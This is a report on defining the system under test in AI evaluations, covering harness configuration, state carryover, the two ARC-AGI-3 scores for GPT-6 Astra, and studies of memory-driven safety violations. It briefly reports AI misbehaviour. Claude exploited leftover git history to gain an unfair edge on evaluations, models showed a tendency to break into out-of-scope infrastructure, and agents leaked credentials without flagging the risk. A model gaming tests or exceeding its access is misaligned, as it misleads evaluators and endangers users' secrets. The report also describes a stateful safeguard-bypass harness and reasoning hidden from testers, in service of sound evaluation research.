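# What counts as the system in an AI evaluation: memory, caches, tools, configuration and the reset between tests

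## The model, the system around it and the state they keep

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, usually under the name of a model. But a chatbot or coding assistant also includes software that assembles the text the model receives, stores its output, carries out the commands it proposes and blocks some of its answers. Changing any of this software can change the score even if the model stays the same.

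In this report, a *model* means the trained parameters, or weights, and the computation they define. The weights are a long list of numbers that training has fixed. Given some text, the computation yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A *system* is the model plus everything around it that can affect its behaviour in use.

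Neither regulators nor testers have settled where the model ends and the system around it begins. Sun and colleagues' *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) offers two pairs of definitions, one conceptual and one for practical work with neural networks, because a single pair could not serve both purposes. In the conceptual pair, a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects them. Data that the system saves as it runs does not clearly belong to any of these parts. That is a problem because saved data can change a test result, just as a new model can.

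### Frozen weights, stored text

Ordinary use of a model reads its weights but doesn't change them. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026), a systems engineer's report from practice, compares the weights to a finished chip and the conversation to working memory, which empties when the machine restarts. A chatbot keeps track of a conversation because the application sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. All of these messages have to fit in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once.

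Continuity between sessions works in much the same way. Some products save notes about a user in a database and paste the relevant ones into a later prompt. Coding agents save files and reopen them in later sessions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats models as stateless predictors and agents as systems that maintain state. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, has also become stateless. Its specification of 28 July 2026 dropped the session identifier, as Andrikopoulos recounts. Any server can now answer any request, and anything that needs to persist has to be stored elsewhere.

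*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what adapts after release. Frozen systems do not adapt. Others adapt through the text of the current session, an external store that outlasts the session, or changes to the weights themselves. Session text and external stores are already widely used, but weight changes driven by experience in deployment are still a research topic. It is therefore reasonable to treat the weights of current products as constant until the developer ships new ones.

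### A notation

One line can hold all of this:

y ~ P(y | x; θ, c, s)

Here x is the input and y the output. The sign ~ means "drawn from", since the same input can produce different outputs. The weights are θ. The *configuration* c is the settings that someone chose before a run and that the run does not change: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the tool list, the sampling settings, the model version requested. The *state* s is anything a run can write and a later step or run can read. A *run* is one attempt by a system at one task, from start to scoring. It may take hundreds of steps, and after each one the state moves on:

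s' = F(s, x, y)

Pacchiardi and colleagues use a close relative of this formula, with a single internal state that contains everything, weights included, and that changes with the input, the output and the feedback from the environment. Splitting that bundle in three is worth the extra symbols because different hands change the pieces. Developers change θ, developers and evaluators change c, and the runs themselves change s. (Feedback, such as the text a tool returns, enters here as part of the next input.)

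The formula also distinguishes random variation from variation caused by differences in s, which look alike in a results file. Two runs with the same x, θ, c and s can end differently by chance, and averaging over enough runs removes the effect of chance. If s differs, the runs draw from different distributions, and repetition only gives a more precise average across those distributions.

Changing c alone can have a large effect on results. Much of c belongs to the *harness*, the software that lets a model carry out a task: prompts, tools, control loop, context handling and retries. Andrikopoulos cites an experiment by Lulla and colleagues, who ran coding agents on 124 code changes from 10 repositories, with and without a file of project instructions. With the file, median runtime was 28.6% lower and the agents produced 16.6% fewer output tokens. Safety results can change much more. According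 to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a measured tendency to break into out-of-scope infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. That figure comes from one developer and one evaluation, so it can't be applied to others. Still, a score that can vary this much with the harness and prompt seems to measure more than the model alone.

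### Placing the components

| Component | Place in the scheme | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | s | Each turn; also compaction, which replaces the older part with a shorter version |
| Memory store: records from past interactions that the system saves and reads again in later sessions | s for the records, c for whether memory is on | The system, during or after a session |
| Retrieval store: a document collection or search index that supplies text for the prompt | c if it stays fixed during the test, s if runs can write to it | Whoever maintains the documents, sometimes the agent |
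| Tool and environment state: files, databases, accounts | s | The agent's actions, other users, the outside world |
| Caches | s | The serving software |
| Safety controls: filters, monitors, access rules, refusal layers | c for the rules, s for any running count | The provider; for counts, the runs |
| Release process | Outside the formula: it selects θ and c | The developer |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes an agent as a harness applied to a model, H[M], and leaves the environment and the success criteria outside. That division suits a paper about whether the model or the harness is to blame for a failure, but it is risky for anybody who has to clean up between tests. The *system boundary* is the declared line between what an evaluation counts as the thing tested and what it counts as surroundings, and a *reset* returns every component inside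 that boundary to a declared starting state. A reset therefore does not cover a repository outside the boundary, even though a file that one run leaves there can help the next run.

Caches belong in the state s because one request can write to a cache and another can read from it, and a fault in the cache can affect the answer. The best known, the KV cache, saves intermediate results of the model's attention computation (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) so that the server need not process the same text twice. Correct reuse should save time without changing the output probabilities, apart from small numerical differences.

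*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats guardrails as part of the harness, which puts a filter with a fixed threshold in c. But some controls count earlier requests. If a provider restricts an account after several flagged requests, the fiftieth test prompt from that account runs on a stricter system than the first.

The release process differs from the others because no run causes it and F does not describe it. A developer can put new weights or a new system prompt behind an unchanged product name. Release records help only partly. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one deployed agent, found that the agent's performance also changed outside the recorded production releases.

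### What counts, and how to count it

No evaluator can record everything. El Filali and Bedar point out that even the type of chip and the numerical precision can alter which tokens a model produces. Some rule has to end the list, and the following one is this report's own, not a standard from the literature: *a component counts if it can differ between runs, or between test and use, and the difference could change the reported result.*

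A log file that no later step reads does not count, even though it differs after every run. A memory store that is empty in the laboratory and full on a customer's account does count, even if it never changes during the test. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) addresses this second kind of difference when it asks providers to report which configuration they evaluated and which contexts remain untested. The word "could" in the rule requires a judgement that depends on the claim. A chip difference that flips one answer in a thousand is irrelevant to a 30-point gap between models but may decide a half-point gap.

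Once a component counts, an evaluator can fix and record it, reset it, or include it in the thing tested.

The natural way to handle configuration is to fix and record it, as people do when they hold the harness constant to compare models. How much to fix depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers this in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to keep scoring comparable in every case, but lets prompts and settings vary by model when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

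Resetting state is appropriate when the claim concerns a single attempt from a known start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from January 2026, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together, and that each trial should begin from a clean environment. However, some resets deliberately keep state. In a separate post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic describes a context reset that clears the conversation and passes the next agent a handoff document with enough state to continue the work. That is good engineering for a long job, but it would be the wrong kind of reset between two tests meant to be independent, because the second would inherit state from the first.

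Including state makes sense when the evaluation studies *carryover*, the effect of one run on the starting conditions or result of another. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes a benchmark for this, CL-Bench. Its task sequences, in six domains from database querying to outbreak forecasting, each contain a hidden structure that only a stateful system can discover over the course of the sequence. A good score on the tenth task does not by itself show that the system learned, since that task may just be easy. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends running a stateful and a reset condition side by side with the same model, tools and budgets, so that only accumulated state can explain a difference. Probing can itself teach the system something, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would suspend learning at each checkpoint while the evaluator measures.

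### One hundred runs and a note

Suppose an agent attempts 100 similar tasks. From a fresh start it succeeds half the time. On run 20 it saves a note in a folder that nobody clears, and the note describes a trick that works on the remaining tasks. The 80 later runs succeed 80% of the time. The expected number of successes is

20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.8 = 10 + 64 = 74,

and the evaluator reports 74%. The agent never had a success rate of 74%. It had one of 50% without the note and one of 80% with it, and the headline figure mixes the two in proportions set by accident. Had the note appeared on run 5, the expected score would have been 78.5%. On run 90 it would have been 53%.

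The usual error bar is also misleading. An evaluator who treats the 100 runs as independent gets a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 83%, which excludes the success rate of a fresh run. Another agent that succeeds in 60% of fresh runs and leaves no notes would score 14 points lower in this evaluation, although it is the better choice for anyone who needs a task done once from a clean start.

Each of the treatments above corrects the reported score differently. Clearing the folder before every run gives 50%. Freezing the folder with the note inside, and recording that, gives 80%. Counting the folder as part of the system means reporting the whole sequence, which is 50% for the first 20 runs and 80% afterwards, with the note as the likely reason for the increase. Each treatment answers a different question, so readers need to know which one the evaluator asked.

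The example is invented, but leftover state has affected real evaluations. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on certain tasks by examining the git history (the log of past changes to a code base) left by previous trials. The guide doesn't give the size of the effect. Leftover state can also lower scores. El Filali and Bedar list stale files, contaminated databases and full disks among the causes of failures that look like a loss of ability.

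### Singapore's guidance on testing systems

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government-backed body, gives the fullest official advice on how testing a system differs from testing a model in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, published on 8 July 2026. AISI calls the model the core engine and the system the complete product around it, with retrieval, guardrails, tools and sometimes several cooperating agents. It says the key difference in testing is context. When a general-purpose model makes things up, it may invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy and an agent with access to the payment system may process the wrong refund. A model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company combines it with the company's own data and filters.

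Much of Singapore AISI's practical advice concerns the test environment, which should resemble production. In the notation above, c and s should match those of actual use. Evaluators should reach the system the way its users do, with the same tools, guardrails and filters. They should also faithfully reproduce tool connections and any memory layers and session management, "including historical interactions that may influence system behaviour".

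The advice's paragraph on sandboxing, however, covers only isolating tests enough to avoid disturbing live systems. It includes no instruction for keeping one test from disturbing the next, which is what went wrong in the hundred runs. The call for realistic memory is compatible with Anthropic's call for a clean start, because a declared starting state need not be empty. An evaluator can write a plausible year of user history, save a *snapshot* (a frozen copy that can be restored later) and load it before every run, provided someone checks that the restoration worked.

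Testers still have to choose which user history to load. The same model with the same settings may score differently with a snapshot of a cautious accountant's year than with one of a teenager's, and the guidance does not specify which to load or how many to try. Singapore AISI lists comparing system tests across deployments as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards that would allow comparison while preserving context.

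## Conversation state and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra

Loading a snapshot sets only the starting point of a run. After that, the harness determines before every step how much of the run so far the model receives. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that builds AI benchmarks, published an example in which this had an unusually large effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model on the same private set of puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% in a harness called Standard and 99.9% in one called Provider Adapter.

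### The games and the scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Human testers solved every game. Each game has several levels, and later levels count more toward the score.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained when the benchmark launched in March 2026, the score for a level is

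min(1, (h / a)²),

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%, so 62.7% is not the share of games that Astra solved. Only actions that change the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points, although the tester pays for the tokens.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning the model does before it answers.

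| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, costing about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

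The headline pair takes the best result from each harness, so it compares max effort with high effort. With both at max, the gap is 35.9 points, still more than the 32.5 points between Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize uses a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be chance, but chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the harnesses.

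### What survives from one move to the next

At each turn the harness sends the model the current frame of the game, written out as text, along with some record of what has happened. The model produces private reasoning r, an action a and perhaps a short note n. The harness carries out the action, receives the next frame and has to build the state that the model will see on the following turn. With s for the old state and x for the frame, the two harnesses do roughly this:

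Standard: s' = T(s, x, a, n)

Provider Adapter: s' = K(s, x, r, a, n)

The Standard line omits the private reasoning r. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as it worked in July. After every action, the harness discarded the model's reasoning and kept the list of past moves with brief notes. The model had a record of its moves but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

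When the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest messages, whatever they contained. The model could therefore lose a rule it had discovered on the first level unless a later note repeated it. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness leaves the model responsible for choosing what to preserve in its visible notes. Astra's notes were dense. An entry from one game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing.

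The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning. A developer using OpenAI's Responses API, the interface that outside software uses to call the company's models, can send the previous response's identifier with each new request, and the API then includes the earlier reasoning automatically.

K stands for compaction. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the server compacts the conversation when the token count crosses a chosen threshold, and returns an item that carries forward the important state and reasoning in fewer tokens. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an account saying that the user's messages stay word for word, while a single encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

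This hidden state does not have to stay on OpenAI's servers. A developer can tell OpenAI not to store the conversation and can instead keep the state in encrypted form, sending it back with the next request. This option matters to ARC Prize because it requires zero-data-retention agreements from the providers it tests. Either way, the tester cannot read the hidden state.

In the notation of the previous section, the weights θ are the same in both harnesses and each game starts from the same place. The harness changes F, the rule that turns one state into the next. Clearing the environment before every game would therefore not remove the difference, because it builds up again within the run. (Memory that lasts across sessions is a separate matter.)

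The bottom row of the table is evidence that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. With effort set to none, Astra should have had no private reasoning to retain, yet the two harnesses' scores are 61.5 points apart, a wider gap than at max effort. If that setting does switch private reasoning off, much of the gain must come from something else that the Provider Adapter preserves, such as a fuller record of past frames and moves. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason in private puts more of its thinking into visible text, which the harness keeps, but this is a guess with little support, since each setting was run only once.

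### The same settings on an earlier model

OpenAI had noticed the effect five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%, which seemed strange for a model that had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. It attributed much of the problem to the discarded reasoning and the truncation. It then ran Sol on the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Its score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

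OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A model that retains its reasoning need not interpret the game afresh before each move, so it thinks less per move and sticks to a plan for longer. Compaction preserves early discoveries and stops the context window from staying nearly full, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance. But both scores are OpenAI's own, and the 38.3% comes from switching on both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize, an outside tester, later confirmed the direction of the effect by testing Astra on private games.

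The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the reply of François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings that every customer can use. The Decoder also recounts tests with Duke University that gave ARC Prize good reason for its original caution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Unlike retained reasoning, that harness contained a person's understanding of one game.

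Chollet conceded that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report settings and costs clearly. The shared official harness may also have put one provider at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

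### Three claims, three harnesses

In May, before any of this, OpenAI had published a scheme that helps to sort the scores. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) works back from the claim an evaluator wants to make to the harness needed to support it.

| Claim | Harness the playbook recommends | ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this when someone sets it up well (strong elicitation) | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | 99.9% |
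| System A does better than system B (controlled comparison) | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | 62.7%, beside other Standard scores |
| The safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest attack that the assumed adversary could credibly mount | None |

When the aim is strong elicitation, a poor harness causes measurement error. The playbook gives an example from OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack with many tool calls. GPT-5.5 did better there when the harness used compaction to preserve relevant context as the interaction grew. Leaving compaction out would underestimate what the model can do, which is worse than overestimating it in a test for dangerous abilities. A small token budget can also lower scores. The playbook cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute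 in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound.

It presents METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, as the example to follow for controlled comparison. METR applies the same tasks, scoring method and small set of reusable harnesses to all the systems in a batch. When METR moved to new evaluation software and expanded its task suite, it announced the change and retested models.

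Safeguard tests need a different kind of harness, because an attacker's ability to keep state is part of the threat. In the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, expert testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that stored a reusable pattern for getting past the safeguards and applied it on later turns. A test that only tried single prompts would have missed that attack, and neither ARC-AGI-3 score measures how well safeguards resist it.

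The playbook also asks evaluators to label a comparison between systems in different optimised set-ups as a system-to-system comparison. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, did not follow that advice very well. Its ARC-AGI-3 row lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings that better match real use and do not target the benchmark, but it does not say that the other two scores come from the official harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own launch coverage.

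Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points when both use the Standard harness, compared with 92.1 points when their scores come from different harnesses. Astra is clearly the stronger model on this test, but more than a third of the 92.1-point lead comes from the difference in harnesses.

### Whether to standardise the harness

OpenAI trains its models to reason in private before acting, with that reasoning kept in the conversation, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. It therefore argues that the Standard harness puts the model in conditions unlike those of its training and ordinary use, rather than revealing a purer version of it. OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should rely on evaluations that use retained reasoning and compaction.

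The opposing view is that such features confound any claim about the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem, because when two models get different scores in different harnesses, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the models. Their discussion of memory closely fits the ARC-AGI-3 case. A model that solves a long task when the harness retrieves old material may fail when the harness drops the oldest text first, because it has lost an observation it needed. They would compare models with the harness and environment held fixed.

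They do not want to standardise products. They think companies should keep improving their harnesses, and that people who want to know which product works best should test whole products. But a developer tunes its harness to its own model, so putting a rival's model into that harness measures how well the rival's model works with a harness designed for another. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's advice to use the settings it deploys. That advice is easy to follow for OpenAI's models, but in a comparison across companies it means using a different harness for each, so the results partly reflect the work of each company's engineers.

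How far a shared harness solves the problem depends on whether harnesses affect all models alike. Write S(m, h) for the expected score of model m in harness h. If each harness simply added a fixed number of points, then

S(m, h) = A(m) + B(h),

and B(h) would cancel whenever an evaluator subtracted one model's score from another's in the same harness. Any shared harness would give the same gap. If some models gain more than others from a harness, the gap depends on which one the evaluator picked, and even the order can change.

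The best evidence that changing the harness can change how models rank comes from *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared harness and tested 15 models. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o had scored 61.2% in the original harness and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In the shared harness, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7% and GPT-4o 28.7%. From the transcripts, Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's wordier output delayed tool calls or broke the expected format. The original scores are those the benchmarks had reported, so changes other than the harness may have contributed. Even so, the more natural conclusion is that the shared harness suited GPT-3.5-Turbo better, not that GPT-3.5-Turbo is the more capable model.

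That is awkward for the position paper, in which Zhu and colleagues write that each harness choice "needs only to be committed and applied identically across runs" for score differences to reflect the models. Using the same harness for every model removes differences between harnesses, but that harness can still suit some models better than others. In *UniACE*, Zhu and colleagues make a more modest and better claim. They say only that they make the harness an explicit condition, not that they eliminate its effects, and they recommend reporting scores as properties of a configuration.

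ARC-AGI-3 may have the same difficulty. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% in its own open-source harness, a figure that needs independent checking. If it holds up, Opus 5 and Astra score about the same when each has a rich harness, but are 32.5 points apart when they have only visible notes. The Standard gap would then be real, but it would mostly measure how well each model manages with little help remembering.

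That is a legitimate thing to measure. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it now reports results from both harnesses with labels. The 62.7% score is evidence of how well Astra works through a minimal shared interface. It also supports ranking Astra against other models in the same interface, subject to the doubt about parity. It does not show the most Astra can do. The 99.9% score is much better evidence of that, since it shows what a customer can obtain with settings that OpenAI sells. Someone deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability should look at the higher kind of figure.

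The comparison with people also depends on the harness. ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels comes from the Provider Adapter runs. That choice has some merit, because human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. They also had no written notepad, which the Standard harness in effect provides. Neither harness reproduces the human test exactly, but the Provider Adapter seems closer on what matters most here, which is whether reasoning carries over between moves.

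### State that the tester cannot read

GPT-6 Astra performed better in the Provider Adapter harness, but testers can see less of what passes from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, all of it is text they can read. In the Provider Adapter harness, some of it is what ARC Prize calls an opaque reasoning state, "which we don't see". The replays still show every action, and the benchmarking harness keeps the model's full responses in local recordings, but these don't show what encrypted items contain.

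If Astra failed a late level and its notes were readable, a tester could check whether the relevant rule had been lost in compaction or was still there and Astra had failed to apply it. The tester cannot distinguish these failures when the memory is an encrypted item. The tester also cannot delete one rule and rerun the level to see whether the score depended on it, or give the same memory to a rival's model. The tester can only include the whole item or leave it out.

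The tester also cannot confirm that the item holds only material from the current game. Nothing suggests that Astra's item held anything else, and ARC Prize's private tasks and data-retention agreements make outside help less likely, but these reasons for trust are weaker than inspecting the item would be. A change in how OpenAI's servers compact text would be equally hard to detect from outside, unless scores changed or OpenAI announced it.

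A tester who holds the encrypted item can save it and send it again without reading it, which gives a partial snapshot of the conversation. Because the server has to interpret the item, a later replay reproduces the original conditions only if the model and the service have not changed.

On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative to compaction in Codex that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. OpenAI said it did this because each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed. It planned to make the feature the default for Astra within weeks, so a test that matched the production settings in early September could soon stop matching them.

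OpenAI says that two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, have used its models' reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5. It grants access when a tester needs the traces to assess deception or deliberate underperformance. ARC Prize already signs confidentiality agreements with providers, so a similar arrangement for retained reasoning and compacted state looks feasible, at least for a sample of games.

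## Long-term memory in an assistant tested as its memory fills

The state behind Astra's two scores builds up within a single game, but an assistant's memory store can build up over months. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether an assistant becomes less safe as its memory fills, even when nobody is attacking it.

One of their examples is an office assistant in a medical practice. Over several months it stores notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Patient B, who also has diabetes, then asks about medication. The assistant retrieves Patient A's records because they resemble the question, and includes details from them in its reply. Storing and searching the notes were both part of its job. The leak happened because the history had grown to include a second patient with the same illness. The assistant could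 not have made this mistake with an empty memory, so a test that starts with one cannot detect it.

### The Enron mailbox

Al-Tawaha and colleagues show why counting an assistant's mistakes over a long series of messages fails as a test for such a problem. They gave an agent the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox holds 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. They counted violations, meaning replies that leak private information, make commitments without authority or give harmful guidance.

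Violations increased as the agent's memory filled, but they also increased for an agent with no memory. As Enron approached its collapse, the volume of email surged and the topics became more sensitive, so both kinds of agent had more opportunities to commit violations. The agents with memory did commit more violations than the agent without, but the curves can't show whether a full memory is riskier than a half-full one, because the emails and the memory (x and s in the notation of the first section) changed together.

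In a purpose-built benchmark, too, harder questions can look like damage accumulating in memory. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) plants misleading entries in an agent's memory and then questions it in three rounds, storing each response before the next round. On the workflow tasks, Qwen3-32B's failure rate rose from 77.1% in the first round to 89.2% in the third, but it also rose from 78.3% to 89.2% without any memory, so the later questions seem to have been harder. Memory clearly mattered on the question-answering tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 27.3% of the time without it and 67.0% with it in the first round. The runs without memory are needed to tell these two cases apart.

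### Freezing the memory and repeating the questions

Al-Tawaha and colleagues address this by keeping the questions the same and changing only the memory. They reset the agent, replay the first ℓ interactions of the stream so that its memory fills in the ordinary way, and freeze the result as a snapshot. They then send the agent a fixed set of test messages, called probes, without writing any of the exchanges to memory, so every probe is run with the same memory. They repeat the same probes on a snapshot built from a longer stretch of the stream. For the office assistants, they took a snapshot every 200 interactions and used 40 probes on each.

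They also generate a second answer to every probe, with the same model and sampling settings but nothing retrieved from memory. They call this baseline NullMemory. Write a for the type of memory and x for a probe. The label U_a(x, ℓ) equals 1, for a memory-induced violation, if all of these conditions hold:

- an automated judge (another language model) marks the answer given with memory as unsafe;
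- the judge marks the answer given without memory as safe;
- the unsafe content matches something that the agent retrieved from memory.

Otherwise the label is 0. The memory-induced violation rate is the average over the set T of probes:

q_a(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ U_a(x, ℓ), summed over every x in T.

Suppose 9 of 40 answers are unsafe with memory. Three of those probes also produce unsafe answers without it, and in another the unsafe content matches nothing in the retrieved material. Five violations remain, so q is 5/40, or 0.125. The comparison without memory removes probes that are dangerous in themselves, as many late Enron emails were. Requiring a match with retrieved content helps remove differences that arise by chance.

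The rate counts only harm. If memory turns an unsafe answer into a safe one, q doesn't fall, so a full account of memory's effect on safety would also need to count those improvements.

Freezing the memory also leaves out a feedback loop, because the test measures how a given memory affects the next answer but not how that answer then changes the memory. In ordinary use, the assistant would store its bad reply to Patient B and might later retrieve it as if it were established fact. Xie and colleagues include this loop. When they added simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the average failure rate rose from 71.6% in the first round to 87.8% in the third. Without that feedback, it rose from 75.9% to 80.1%.

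### What kind of memory matters

Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied the design to Enron mailboxes and to two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each. One stream simulates a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient storylines, and the other simulates a university registrar's office over six semesters. They compared eight types of memory, from a plain list of everything to a tree of summaries.

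On the synthetic streams, the rate climbed to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for four of the eight memory types, all of which can search far back in the history for material that resembles the current message. The rate for short-term memory, which supplies only the most recent items, stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On Enron the rates were lower, around 0.05 to 0.15, but they also rose, and the types ranked in the same order.

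A plausible explanation is that a wider search over a longer history is more likely to find something that resembles the question but belongs to another person or time. In one registrar example, a student asks about graduating after spring 2024, and the agent replies that 29 credits remain, a figure from a spring 2023 audit.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also blame summaries, which can merge separate facts into a claim that nobody made. In their example, one email gives a severance payment of £15,000 and another gives £25,000. The memory stores a range, and the agent promises a third employee £20,000. Such merging surely happens, but the comparison between types of memory is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. They list Generative Agents, which adds periodic reflections to its stored observations, among the designs that often retrieve summaries. Yet their appendix gives it a summarisation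 score of only 0.15 out of 1, because it mostly retrieves original text. Long-Term Memory, which retrieves no summaries, is also among the four types that rose steeply. The breadth of the search fits the results better than the use of summaries does.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues then changed the order of the history to see whether the sequence of events mattered. When they shuffled blocks of 50 interactions, the rise largely remained. When they shuffled every interaction, several types still showed a rise, although the rate for MemTree, the tree of summaries, fell substantially. They conclude that the accumulated content matters more than its order. That seems right, but a longer history contains both more material and later material, some of which may happen to lie closer to the probes. Changing the order within a given history does not separate the effect of having more material from the effect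 of having later material.

### Agents that can read credentials

The office assistants only write replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works in the user's computing environment and can use files, the command line and outside services. These agents keep their memory in ordinary text files.

Here, a simple text search can detect violations without a judge. The researchers put unique marker strings into configuration and credential files, where passwords and keys would normally be. The agent may read those files as part of its work but must not expose the values. The search looks for the markers in the agent's reply, the files it writes and the log of its tool calls. It covers all three because an agent can leave a password out of its reply but still write it to a log.

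The test concerns a different failure from the one in the medical practice. In each of 20 probes, the agent has a note it wrote earlier on how to do a routine job, such as checking that a service is running. Following the note carelessly would expose a credential. The researchers keep the note the same but surround it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated exchanges with developers. They test four models in seven combinations of model and platform.

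The violation rate increased with the amount of memory in all seven. It rose most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, so the platform mattered as well as the model. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

With 20 probes, GPT-5.4's two rates amount to 2 and 6 violations, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The agreement among all seven combinations is more convincing. The reason the rate rises is less clear. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the memory grows, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes handling credentials seem normal. Their filler text would produce both effects. Repeating the test with the same amount of text about cooking would help separate them.

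### How much the rates can bear

The highest rates come from probes that Al-Tawaha and colleagues selected to be difficult. They ran a pilot and kept harmless-looking messages on which at least one type of memory had led to a violation. This makes an effect easier to see with only 40 probes, but a rate of 0.4 is not an estimate of how often an assistant fails in an office. The selection might also exaggerate the slope if the pilot used agents whose memories were already full. They report that a random set of messages shows the same upward trend at lower rates, which is better evidence for a general effect.

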